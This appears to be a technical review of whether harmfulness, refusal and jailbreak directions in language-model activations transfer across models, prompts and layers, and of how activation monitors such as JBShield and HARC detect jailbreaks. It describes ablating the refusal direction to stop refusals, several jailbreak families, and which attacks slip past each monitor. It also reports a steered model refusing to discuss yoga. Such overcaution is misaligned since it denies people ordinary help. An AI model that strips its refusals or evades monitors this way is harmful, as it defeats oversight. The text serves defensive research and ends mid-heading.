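# Are the harmfulness, refusal and jailbreak directions in language models stable across models and prompts?

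## What is a concept direction, and what would make it stable?

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's internal activations along which texts that have some property separate from texts that lack it. The property might be the sentiment of a film review or the gender of a noun. The properties that matter most for safety are whether a request is harmful, whether the model is about to refuse it, and whether someone has disguised it to get past the refusal. Researchers can compute such a direction from a few hundred example prompts. Some safety monitors use these directions while a model runs and raise an alarm when a prompt falls too far along one. These monitors work only if the direction keeps tracking the same property as attacks, prompts and the model change.

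Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a harmful request rewritten so that the model answers it. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a jailbreak defence, sorts the known attacks into five families: prompts that people write by hand and share online, strings of characters that a search algorithm optimises, templates that a second language model refines, rewordings that split up or hide the request, and encodings such as Base64 or a translation into Zulu. These attacks look nothing alike to a reader, but one detector could catch them all if they produced the same pattern inside the model.

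### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of $d$ numbers. Every layer then adds something to that list. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the vector $x_i^{(l)}$ for token $i$ at the start of layer $l$ changes in two steps:

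$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP step, a small feed-forward network, works on one token at a time. The running sum is the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation, written $h$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the width $d$ as hundreds in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, it is 4,096.

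To get one activation per prompt, researchers have to choose a token and a layer. Most people take the last token, because attention can carry information to it from the whole prompt. Even with the same model and prompts, a concept's direction can change a lot between layers, so it has to be defined at a particular layer. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, followed 17 concepts through 29 models and compared each concept's direction at the start and end of a stretch of layers in which the concept takes shape. The cosine of the angle between the two directions (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles) averaged 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would have given about 0.97.

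### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that concepts correspond to directions. Its best-known illustration uses vectors that stand for single words, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, that networks represent all their features as linear directions, from a weak version, that they represent some of them this way. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, but it doesn't imply that any particular concept has a direction.

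How well a linear classifier can read a concept from a model's activations can depend on how the concept is described, as one case in the survey shows. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello, then used linear classifiers to read the state of the board from its activations. The classifiers were 62 to 75 percent accurate when the stones were labelled "black" or "white", but 99 percent accurate when they were labelled "my" or "your". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only when it names the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset, and that evidence from one model need not carry over to another. A detector built for one model may therefore not work on the next.

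### Three ways to find a direction

All three common methods start from activations with labels, say $y=1$ for harmful requests and $y=0$ for harmless ones.

The simplest takes the average activation of each class and subtracts:

$$v_{\mathrm{DM}} = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad \mu_y = \frac{1}{N_y}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y} h_i .$$

Arditi and colleagues computed this direction, called the difference-in-means direction, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They got one candidate for each combination of a layer and a token that the chat format inserts after the user's text. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts.

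A linear probe fits a classifier instead. The usual choice is logistic regression,

$$p(y=1\mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

with $w$ and $b$ chosen to minimise the prediction error (cross-entropy) on the training prompts. The direction is $w/\lVert w\rVert$. Difference in means depends only on the centres of the two clouds of points. The probe also takes account of their shape, so it can lean away from a coordinate that differs between the classes on average but varies a lot within each, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that it may separate the classes better for this reason. Often the two methods barely differ. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the cosine between them was 0.99 and 0.98 for compassion in a Llama and a Qwen model, and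 0.94 for honesty in Llama. For honesty in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more, it fell to 0.80.

The third method works on pairs. Match each harmful prompt with a harmless one, subtract their activations to get $\delta_i = h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}$, and stack the $N$ differences as the rows of a matrix $D$. The direction is the top singular vector of $D$, the unit vector $v$ that makes $\lVert Dv\rVert$ as large as possible. Zhang and colleagues use this method in JBShield, pairing the prompts at random. With $m$ for the mean of the $\delta_i$, which is also the difference in means of the paired prompts,

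$$\frac{1}{N}\lVert Dv\rVert^2 = (v^\top m)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_i\big(v^\top \delta_i\big).$$

The first term is larger for directions more closely aligned with the difference in means, and the second is larger for directions along which the pairs vary more, whatever the reason. If every pair differs by exactly the same vector, the variance is zero and both methods return its direction. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out that ordinary principal component analysis finds no direction in this case, because it subtracts the mean first. If the pairs vary a lot, the two methods can return perpendicular directions. For example, two pairs with differences $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$ have mean $(1,0)$, but their top singular vector is $(0,1)$.

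The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary, since $v$ and $-v$ fit the data equally well. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, chooses the sign by checking which class has the larger average projection onto the vector. Papers that report a cosine between two "harmfulness directions" may therefore be comparing the outputs of different methods, and some of the disagreement between the directions can come from the method alone.

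### Removing a direction and adding it

A direction that separates two classes of text might be a by-product that the model never uses. To test whether it affects behaviour, researchers intervene on the activations. Ablation removes whatever part of an activation lies along the unit vector $\hat v = v/\lVert v\rVert$:

$$h' = h - (\hat v^\top h)\,\hat v .$$

Steering adds a multiple of the direction, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues studied thirteen open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they found a direction whose ablation at every layer and token largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the same direction at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

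Ablation depends only on the line through $v$, while steering also depends on the vector's length and sign. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, object that the ablation and steering results in the refusal experiments are taken as evidence for one object when they concern two. This objection seems fairly minor within a single model. It matters more across models, where adding a vector of length 10 may have a small effect in one model and a large effect in another.

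A direction can also steer a model successfully but classify new prompts badly. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, looked for the direction of grammatical number in GPT-2, an old and small language model. In their training sentences, singular subjects nearly always appeared in simple constructions and plural subjects with a relative clause. The test sentences reversed this pairing. At one layer, the difference-in-means direction classified only 6 percent of the test sentences correctly, much worse than guessing. Yet intervening along that direction pushed the model towards the opposite verb form more strongly than any of the eight alternatives they compared. A successful steering experiment is poor evidence that a detector built on the same direction will work on new prompts.

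### Scores, rankings and thresholds

A detector computes a score from an activation $h$, usually $s = v^\top h$ or the probe's $w^\top h + b$, and flags the input when the score passes a threshold $\tau$.

AUROC (some papers write AUC) is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but rather misleading about how they perform in deployment. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that score above the chosen threshold $\tau$. At a rate of 1 percent, an operator who handles a million harmless prompts a day gets 10,000 false alarms.

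A detector can rank every harmful prompt above every harmless one and still have a useless threshold. Suppose four harmless prompts score 1, 2, 3 and 4, four harmful ones score 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the threshold is 5. AUROC is 1.0 and there are no false alarms. If an update to the model adds 5 to every score, the harmless prompts score 6 to 9 and the harmful ones 11 to 14. AUROC is still 1.0 because the order has not changed, but every harmless prompt is now a false alarm. Applying any other strictly increasing function to the scores would also leave AUROC unchanged.

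Both measures also depend on which harmless prompts are in the test. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, ran harmfulness probes on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of benign requests that sound dangerous. The probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of them as harmful. Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in topic or wording are called hard negatives. If the only harmless prompts in a test are requests for recipes and holiday plans, a detector can look far better than it is.

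### Why vectors from two models do not compare

The cosine between harmfulness directions from two different models is generally meaningless. If the models have different widths, it can't even be computed, because a vector with 3,584 entries and one with 5,120 have no dot product.

Equal widths do not help much, because the axes of the residual stream are close to arbitrary. Every part of the model reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices. If we take any rotation $R$ and replace each writing matrix $W$ by $RW$ and each reading matrix $W$ by $WR^\top$, every activation $h$ becomes $Rh$. Each reader then computes $WR^\top R h = Wh$, the same as before, so the model produces the same text from different activations. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this on a 200-million-parameter model, after replacing its normalisation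 step with one that treats all directions alike. A random rotation changed the prediction error by less than retraining from a different random seed would.

They also found that in an ordinary trained model a few coordinates, typically 20 to 60 out of 1,280 at a given layer, take extreme values, which should not happen if the axes had no significance at all. The suspected cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts step sizes separately for each coordinate. Some axes therefore have a special role within a model, but this is no reason to expect axis 17 to have the same role in two different models.

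Two dimensions are enough to see the consequence. Let model B be model A turned by 90 degrees, and run the same four prompts through both:

| Prompt | Activation in A | Activation in B | Score in A with A's direction | Score in B with A's direction | Score in B with B's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful 1 | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| harmful 2 | (3, −1) | (1, 3) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
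| harmless 1 | (−3, 1) | (−1, −3) | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| harmless 2 | (−3, −1) | (1, −3) | −3 | 1 | −3 |

The difference in means is $(6,0)$ in A and $(0,6)$ in B, or $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ at unit length, so the cosine between them is 0. Each direction separates the prompts perfectly in its own model, with an AUROC of 1.0, but A's direction has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 when applied to B. The two models still contain the same information in the same arrangement, and rotating A's direction by 90 degrees gives B's.

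When a developer trains a finished model further, however, the new model starts from the old one's coordinates, so the raw cosine between the two models' directions for a concept gives some indication of how far the concept has moved.

### How large is a large cosine?

When two vectors share a space, the cosine between them should be compared with what chance would produce. In 4,096 dimensions, a published cosine of 0.3 is far larger than chance would produce, even though it would seem small in two or three dimensions.

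The cosine between two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. By symmetry, we can rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis, which makes the cosine equal to the other vector's first coordinate, $u_1$. That vector's squared coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so $E[u_1^2] = 1/d$. For $d = 4096$, the typical size is $1/64$, or about 0.016. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved the sharper result that the angles' deviations from 90 degrees, multiplied by $\sqrt{d-2}$, approach a standard normal distribution as $d$ grows. At $d = 4096$, a cosine of 0.3 is about 19 standard deviations from zero. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives an upper bound of $2\exp(-(d-1)\epsilon^2/2)$ on the probability that a random vector's cosine with a fixed concept vector exceeds $\epsilon$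 in size, which is roughly $2 \times 10^{-80}$ for $\epsilon = 0.3$ in the same dimension.

A cosine of 0.3 is therefore larger than we would expect from random vectors, but far too small for the two directions to count as the same. The angle between them is about 73 degrees, and only 9 percent of either unit vector's squared length lies along the other. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) re-estimated one model's refusal direction from 100 random subsets of prompts and found a mean cosine of 0.96 with a fixed reference direction. With only 32 prompts of each kind and a hand-picked reference, the mean was 0.84. An unchanged direction, estimated with ordinary sampling noise, gives cosines in that range.

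But the chance level of 0.016 is probably too low a baseline, because it assumes that vectors spread evenly over all directions. In real activations, a few coordinates vary far more than the rest, so the directions for two unrelated concepts may both have large components along those coordinates, which would raise their cosine well above 0.016. Other concepts in the same model give a better baseline. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety and compared the safety direction's movement with theirs.

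### Four senses of "stable"

A claim that a direction is stable, universal or transferable can mean at least four things.

1. The recipe works in each model. Someone runs labelled prompts through the new model, computes a fresh direction there, and the fresh direction does its job. The thirteen refusal directions of Arditi and colleagues are stable in this sense and only this one, since the experiment computed each from scratch. Models A and B in the table pass as well, with a cosine of 0.
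2. The same vector works unchanged. The old $v$ scores the new activations with no adjustment. This is the natural question for new prompts in the same model, or for a model and its further-trained successor.
3. The vector works after an alignment map. Someone runs a set of shared texts, which need no labels, through both models and fits a function that carries one set of activations onto the other. The function then carries the direction across. A strict choice is a Procrustes rotation, which may turn or reflect the space but not stretch it.
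4. The same threshold works. The old $\tau$ still catches about the same share of attacks at about the same false-alarm rate.

Stability in one sense is weak evidence of stability in the others. The recipe can work everywhere even if no vector transfers, as in the table. A vector can also transfer perfectly while its threshold fails, as in the example where every score rose by 5.

Alignment maps create two problems of their own. First, a flexible enough map can fit almost anything. Yao and colleagues cite a proof that a comparison allowing any invertible linear map generally cannot tell two sets of activations apart when the width is at least the number of sample texts. The test therefore has to use texts that were not used to fit the map. Second, probes and steering vectors need different treatment. If the map takes $h$ to $Ah$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, but a probe's weights $w$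 must become $A^{-\top}w$ for its scores to stay the same. The two rules agree when $A$ is a rotation but not when it is a stretch. For example, suppose $A$ multiplies the first of two coordinates by 10, and the steering vector and probe both start as $(1,1)$. The steering vector becomes $(10,1)$ and the probe becomes $(0.1,1)$, so their cosine drops from 1 to about 0.2.

The four senses also differ in what an operator needs to do after a failure. If only the threshold fails, the operator can score a sample of harmless prompts on the new model and move $\tau$ until the false-alarm rate is acceptable again, without collecting new attacks. If the vector fails but an alignment map would correct it, the operator needs access to both models' activations on the same texts. If neither the vector nor the map works, the operator has to repeat the recipe on the new model, which requires labelled examples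 of harmful requests and, for a jailbreak direction, of attacks that succeed against that model.

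## What do the harmfulness, refusal and jailbreak directions each mark?

To repeat the method on a new model, a researcher has to choose two sets of prompts to compare and a token at which to read the activations. Different choices give different directions, but papers sometimes use the same name for them. A claim that "the jailbreak direction" is stable is therefore hard to assess without knowing which prompts were used to compute it.

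### The prompts decide the direction

A difference-in-means direction marks every average difference between two sets of prompts, including ones the researcher never considered. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that every prompt in AdvBench, a popular set of harmful instructions, ended with a full stop, while those in Alpaca, a common source of harmless ones, almost never did. A classifier using only the final punctuation separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. A "harmfulness direction" read at the last token could therefore partly mark the full stop, so Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before computing any direction.

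Jailbreaks bring in a third set of prompts. Write $\mu_b$, $\mu_h$ and $\mu_j$ for the mean activations of benign prompts, plain harmful prompts and jailbroken prompts. Then

$$\mu_j - \mu_b = (\mu_j - \mu_h) + (\mu_h - \mu_b).$$

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, harmfulness and role-play, and the means are $(0,0)$ for benign prompts, $(4,0)$ for harmful prompts and $(3,6)$ for jailbroken prompts. Harmful minus benign is $(4,0)$, which marks only harmfulness. Jailbroken minus harmful is $(-1,6)$, which is nearly all role-play. Jailbroken minus benign is $(3,6)$, which mixes the two but is mostly role-play. On this last direction, a harmless role-play at $(0,6)$ scores 36, while a plain request for a bomb recipe at $(4,0)$ scores only 12. A detector built from jailbroken and benign prompts could therefore mostly detect role-play, and a test would not reveal this unless it included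 harmless role-plays.

Researchers can also compare attacks that succeeded with attacks that failed. If both groups use the same kind of disguise, this comparison cancels most of the disguise's effect and leaves whatever determines whether an attack succeeds. People could reasonably call any of the last three a jailbreak direction.

### The refusal direction

The refusal direction comes from Arditi and colleagues, who computed it by comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones, rather than refused instructions with answered ones. Chat models refuse nearly all plain harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so both ways of sorting the prompts produce nearly the same groups. We therefore can't tell from this comparison alone whether the direction marks harmfulness or refusal.

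The refusal direction is named for the effects of intervening on it. Ablating it largely stopped refusals, and adding it produced them. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The results are good evidence that the direction controls refusal, but they don't establish what it represents. A model would decline to discuss yoga if adding a vector made it treat yoga as dangerous, and it would also decline if the vector triggered refusal directly.

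### JBShield's two concepts

JBShield, the defence by Zhang and colleagues, uses two contrasts. It works as follows:

1. Take the top singular vector of the paired differences between harmful and benign prompts, read at the last token. Zhang and colleagues call this vector, $v_t$, the "toxic concept". It concerns harmful requests, whether or not the language is abusive.
2. Do the same with jailbroken prompts and plain harmful ones. The result, $v_j$, is the "jailbreak concept".
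3. For each concept, use the layer at which the paired activations have the lowest average cosine, since the two classes differ most there.
4. For a new prompt with activation $h_x$, compute

$$s_t = \cos(h_x - \mu_b,\; v_t), \qquad s_j = \cos(h_x - \mu_h,\; v_j),$$

   each at its own layer.
5. Flag the prompt only if $s_t \ge T_t$ and $s_j \ge T_j$. The thresholds are the values that maximise the true-positive rate minus the false-alarm rate on the calibration prompts.

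The rule requires both conditions because a plain harmful request should trigger only the toxic concept, and a harmless role-play should trigger only the jailbreak concept. The model will probably refuse the plain harmful request on its own.

To interpret the vectors, Zhang and colleagues multiplied each one by the model's output matrix, which converts activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and listed the tokens with the highest scores. At layer 24 of Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, harmful minus benign gave "caution", "warning", "disclaimer" and "ethical". They repeated the exercise for nine attacks:

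| Attack | How it disguises the request | Some top tokens, jailbroken minus benign | Some top tokens, jailbroken minus harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJP | prompts that people share online | understood, received | understood, Hello |
| GCG | a suffix found by gradient search | caution, warning | CHANT, plaat |
| SAA | a template plus a suffix found by random search | sure, sorry | sure, mystery |
| AutoDAN | an evolved role-play | character, caution | character, persona |
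| PAIR | rewriting by a second model | caution, disclaimer | yes, sure |
| DrAttack | splitting and reassembling the request | caution, unfortunately | sure, response |
| Puzzler | indirect clues | bekan, implement | bekan, occas |
| Zulu | translation into Zulu | translate, sorry | translate, IMIT |
| Base64 | encoding | decode, unfortunately | decode, reception |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models still recognise the harmful content inside a jailbreak, and that the attack works by adding something that overrides that recognition. The tokens fit this account fairly well for GCG, PAIR and DrAttack, but badly for Puzzler, where neither list is obviously connected with harm or compliance. For Zulu and Base64, much of the jailbroken-minus-benign vector seems to reflect the encoding, as we would expect from the sum of differences above. The lists leave out unreadable characters, so they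 look tidier than the raw output.

A vector that favours "caution" and "sorry" at the last token may mark a coming refusal rather than the harmfulness of the request, because the model is about to produce the first word of its reply. The toxic concept uses the same contrast as the refusal direction, at nearly the same place. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier papers often call the vector from benign to harmful prompts the refusal direction.

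The jailbreak tokens differ a lot between attacks and include "sure", "persona" and "decode". The underlying vectors may still have a shared part, but finding out requires comparing them directly across attack families.

JBShield detected jailbreaks well, with an average F1 score of 0.94 across five models (Mistral-7B, two sizes of Vicuna, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B) and the nine attacks. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are correct and the share of attacks caught. The lowest scores were 0.75 for Puzzler on Vicuna-13B and 0.80 for DrAttack on Mistral. But Zhang and colleagues calibrated the detector separately for each attack on each model, using 30 benign, 30 harmful and 30 jailbroken prompts, so the average covers dozens of jailbreak vectors, each tested on the kind of attack that produced it. The benign prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with few hard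 negatives.

One further experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, did use hard negatives. They took 850 AutoDAN prompts and replaced each malicious request with a harmless one, but kept the role-play. The detector should have found the jailbreak concept but not the toxic one. It wrongly found the toxic concept in 23 prompts on Llama2-7B, 57 on Llama3-8B and 79 on Vicuna-7B, but in 692 on Mistral-7B and 686 on Vicuna-13B. In those last two models, the vector meant to mark harmfulness responds strongly to role-play. So although the same method gave a detector with a good F1 score in all five models, the vectors do not mark quite the same thing.

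Zhang and colleagues also tested changing the activations. When JBShield detected a jailbreak, it added a multiple of the toxic vector and subtracted a multiple of the jailbreak vector. This cut the average attack success rate from 61 percent to 2 percent. The rate was 12 percent without adding the toxic vector and 13 percent without subtracting the jailbreak vector. So both vectors influence behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show whether the toxic vector represents harm or triggers refusal, because adding either kind of vector would produce the same benefit.

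Like Arditi and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues computed their directions separately for each model, so their results too are evidence that the same method works across models, but not that it produces the same vector in each.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Separating harmfulness from refusal requires prompts that have one without the other, such as harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds and read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, including the markers that the chat format adds after the instruction. They chose these two tokens because deleting the closing markers made models refuse far fewer harmful instructions, which suggested that the refusal forms at those markers.

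At each token, Zhao and colleagues formed one cluster from harmful prompts the model refused and another from harmless prompts it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to each harmful prompt the model answered and each harmless prompt it refused. At the last instruction token, the answered harmful prompts tended to lie closer to the harmful cluster, and the refused harmless prompts lay closer to the harmless one. At the final token, prompts instead grouped by whether the model refused them. The difference between the clusters at the last instruction token gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the final token gives a refusal direction. In Llama2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

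Steering along either the harmfulness or the refusal direction made Qwen2, Llama2 and Llama3 refuse harmless requests, so the usual test of whether steering causes refusal can't tell the two apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They described a user's request, asked the model whether it could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

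The reverse case makes it less likely that the "No" stayed unchanged only because the refusal direction had no effect. For a request to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No", even though "No" here means the request is harmless. Subtracting the harmfulness direction also gave "No". The refusal direction seems to push the model towards words of refusal, whatever they mean in context.

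A commenter on the online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal, since a real refusal means declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name and that the direction may encode something as shallow as producing refusal words. They expected that if they stopped asking for one of the two fixed answers, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No". The objection to the label seems right to me, but it only slightly weakens the finding that the two directions have different effects.

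Zhao and colleagues also found that the refusal signal was weak overall on jailbroken prompts, while the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some of them. Latent Guard, their classifier based on the harmfulness clusters, correctly classified 75 percent of persuasion-based jailbreaks on Qwen2. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content, correctly classified 17.8 percent.

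Llorente-Saguer compared ordinary chat models with "abliterated" versions, whose weights have been edited to remove the refusal direction. In four model families with around a billion parameters or fewer, the AUROC for detecting harmful prompts differed by at most 0.003 between the two versions. This suggests that harmfulness and refusal are separate inside the model, because removing the refusal direction should otherwise have made harmful prompts harder to detect.

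In the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer also summarised the same activations at the same layer in two ways, using either the last token's values or the largest value of each coordinate over the prompt's tokens. The resulting harm directions were 73 degrees apart on average (a cosine of about 0.29). Each direction still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones well when applied to the other kind of summary, with AUROCs from 0.91 to 0.99. Removing the last-token direction lowered the AUROC of last-token detection by 0.19 to 0.40, but changed the AUROC of detection from the coordinate maxima by no more than 0.02.

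Part of that angle may come from taking the maximum of each coordinate. The result depends on the axes, which are close to arbitrary, and usually isn't the activation of any single token. The low cosine in Llama2 is cleaner evidence, because both of those directions come from single tokens. Llorente-Saguer concludes more cautiously that a probe finds a direction specific to how one reads the activations, and that this direction need not be the feature the model uses.

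### How the separation varies with layer and model

The angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to compute the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and the refusal direction after the chat markers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between them peaked around layer 12 and fell in the late layers, where the directions were nearly perpendicular. Qwen-2.5-7B had no peak in the middle layers, and the cosine stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network.

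They then looked at the model's reply, averaging activations over its first 32 tokens. For each harmful prompt they obtained a refusal, and also a harmful answer, which they produced by ablating the refusal direction. This allowed two new contrasts:

$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar h_{\text{harmful answer}} - \bar h_{\text{benign answer}}, \qquad v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful answer}} .$$

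The refusal contrast is better controlled than the original one because the prompts are the same on both sides. In Llama, the cosine between these two reply directions fell from 0.45 at layer 12 to 0.27 at layer 27. In Qwen, it rose from 0.42 to 0.69. A cosine of 0.69 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which makes it hard to describe the two directions as separate concepts.

Chua and colleagues report that the reply directions separate in five model families, and that each concept's prompt and reply directions stay positively aligned. However, they made this comparison at a layer chosen by the score

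$$\big(1-|\cos(v_{\text{harm}},v_{\text{ref}})|\big)\big(1-|\cos(v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}},v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}})|\big)\,|\cos(v_{\text{harm}},v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}})|\,|\cos(v_{\text{ref}},v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}})| ,$$

which is highest where the pattern they are looking for is clearest. The result shows that each model has some layer with roughly this structure, which is weaker than showing that the structure holds throughout. Their account of Qwen is also inconsistent. The five-family comparison lists its prompt directions among the most entangled, despite the low cosines they give elsewhere.

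### Which attacks suppress which direction

Chua and colleagues ran successful attacks of three kinds through the models and measured how far each prompt moved along the two directions. In Llama at layer 27, they found:

| Prompt | Harmfulness, before the reply | Refusal, before the reply | During the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | active | active | both active |
| DAN, which gives the model a persona | active | suppressed | both active |
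| PAIR, which rewrites the request | negative | active | both active |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | near benign | near benign | both weakly active |

With DAN, the harmfulness signal remains but the refusal signal is lost, which fits Zhao and colleagues' account. PAIR shows the opposite pattern. Chua and colleagues suggest that its rewrites resemble educational or safety-minded questions. A monitor that reads only the harmfulness direction before the reply would therefore tend to catch DAN and miss PAIR, while one that reads only the refusal direction would tend to catch PAIR and miss DAN. Neither monitor would detect much signal from CodeAttack until the model started answering.

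A high score on the refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal. These PAIR attacks succeeded, so the model complied even though its activations at layer 27 lay towards refusal. Layer 27 may be too late to affect the decision, or the push along the refusal direction may have been too small.

The reply column may overstate how easily a monitor could detect these signals, because Chua and colleagues measured each kind of prompt at the token where its signal peaked, and a monitor wouldn't know that token in advance. The pattern was also less clear in Qwen. At the layer they plotted, DAN and PAIR had moderate to high scores on both prompt directions, although CodeAttack again overlapped with benign prompts.

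HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) is a fine-tuning method based on these findings. It trains the model so that harmful prompts activate both directions together, before and during the reply. Averaged over four attacks, the attack success rate fell from 43 to 9 percent on Llama and from 63 to 13 percent on Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered it only to 16 and 26 percent. CodeAttack's success rate fell least, from 35 to 29 percent on Llama, as would be expected if the training has almost no signal to amplify on those prompts. These results are reasonable evidence that the two directions affect whether an attack works, at least in these models.

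### Toxic language is a different property

Harmfulness is different from toxicity, which means abusive or offensive language. For example, a polite request for a nerve agent recipe is harmful but not toxic, and a request to translate an insult may be harmless even though it contains toxic language. The two are easy to confuse, especially when a paper calls its harmfulness direction "toxic".

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of detectors included as a baseline Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity. Its accuracy was at most 0.14 on any of the nine attacks in any model, and 0.00 in most cases. These figures probably count only the attacks, because a detector that flagged nothing would score 0.5 on an even mix of attacks and harmless prompts. They still imply that most jailbreaks contain little language that a toxicity filter would flag.

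Researchers studied toxicity directions before refusal directions. In *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021) used BERT, an older model that turns sentences into vectors and does not chat. They masked the most toxic word in a sentence, then the next, until a classifier put the chance of toxicity below 25 percent. Subtracting the masked sentence's vector from the original's gave a toxic direction for that sentence, and principal component analysis over many sentences gave a subspace. After they removed the subspace, almost no toxic representations remained. This held across several collections of toxic text, from sources such as Wikipedia discussions and news comments. However, they kept only examples that a classifier rated as clearly toxic, so they did not test the borderline cases, where a subspace would be most likely to fail.

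More recent papers test whether a model's layers share toxic directions. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) shifted average activations at layers 1 and 24 along a toxic direction from layer 14. The highest-scoring tokens changed from harmless to toxic, which the paper takes as a sign that the direction is shared across the model. This test looks weak because converting an activation into token scores is a linear operation, so adding a large enough multiple of a vector that raises the scores of swear words will make them the highest-scoring tokens at any layer. In GPT-2, *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) found that toxic directions were very similar between some pairs of layers but not others. Directions from the middle layers gave obscenities, while the direction from the last layer gave words such as "and" and "the".

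Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, covered four models, including GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B. They let each model continue 2,000 prompts that tend to elicit abuse and identified the toxic tokens in the continuations. For each toxic token $y$, they computed how its log-probability changes with the final activation $h$. When the output layer is linear, with a vector $w_v$ for each token $v$, this gradient is

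$$\nabla_h \log p(y\mid h) = w_y - \sum_v p(v\mid h)\,w_v ,$$

which points from the average predicted token towards the toxic one. The top singular vectors of these gradients span their toxicity subspace. Removing activations' components in it reduced measured toxicity by 38 percent in Mistral-7B. The formula also makes the difference from harmfulness concrete, since this subspace concerns which offensive words the model is about to write, and an answer to the nerve agent request might contain none.

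Singh and colleagues fitted a new subspace in each model, so their result is again evidence that the fitting method works across models. Wang and colleagues tested across text datasets, but only with BERT. There is little evidence on whether one model's toxicity subspace works in another, or on how toxicity directions relate to harmfulness directions in the same model.

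## Is each concept one direction or several?

Harmfulness and refusal have different directions, but each concept may itself need more than one. If refusal spans several dimensions, two researchers can find nearly perpendicular refusal directions in the same model and both be right. Because a cosine compares only two vectors, a low cosine between the directions found before and after some change would then be weak evidence that the model represents the concept differently.

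### Comparing subspaces instead of vectors

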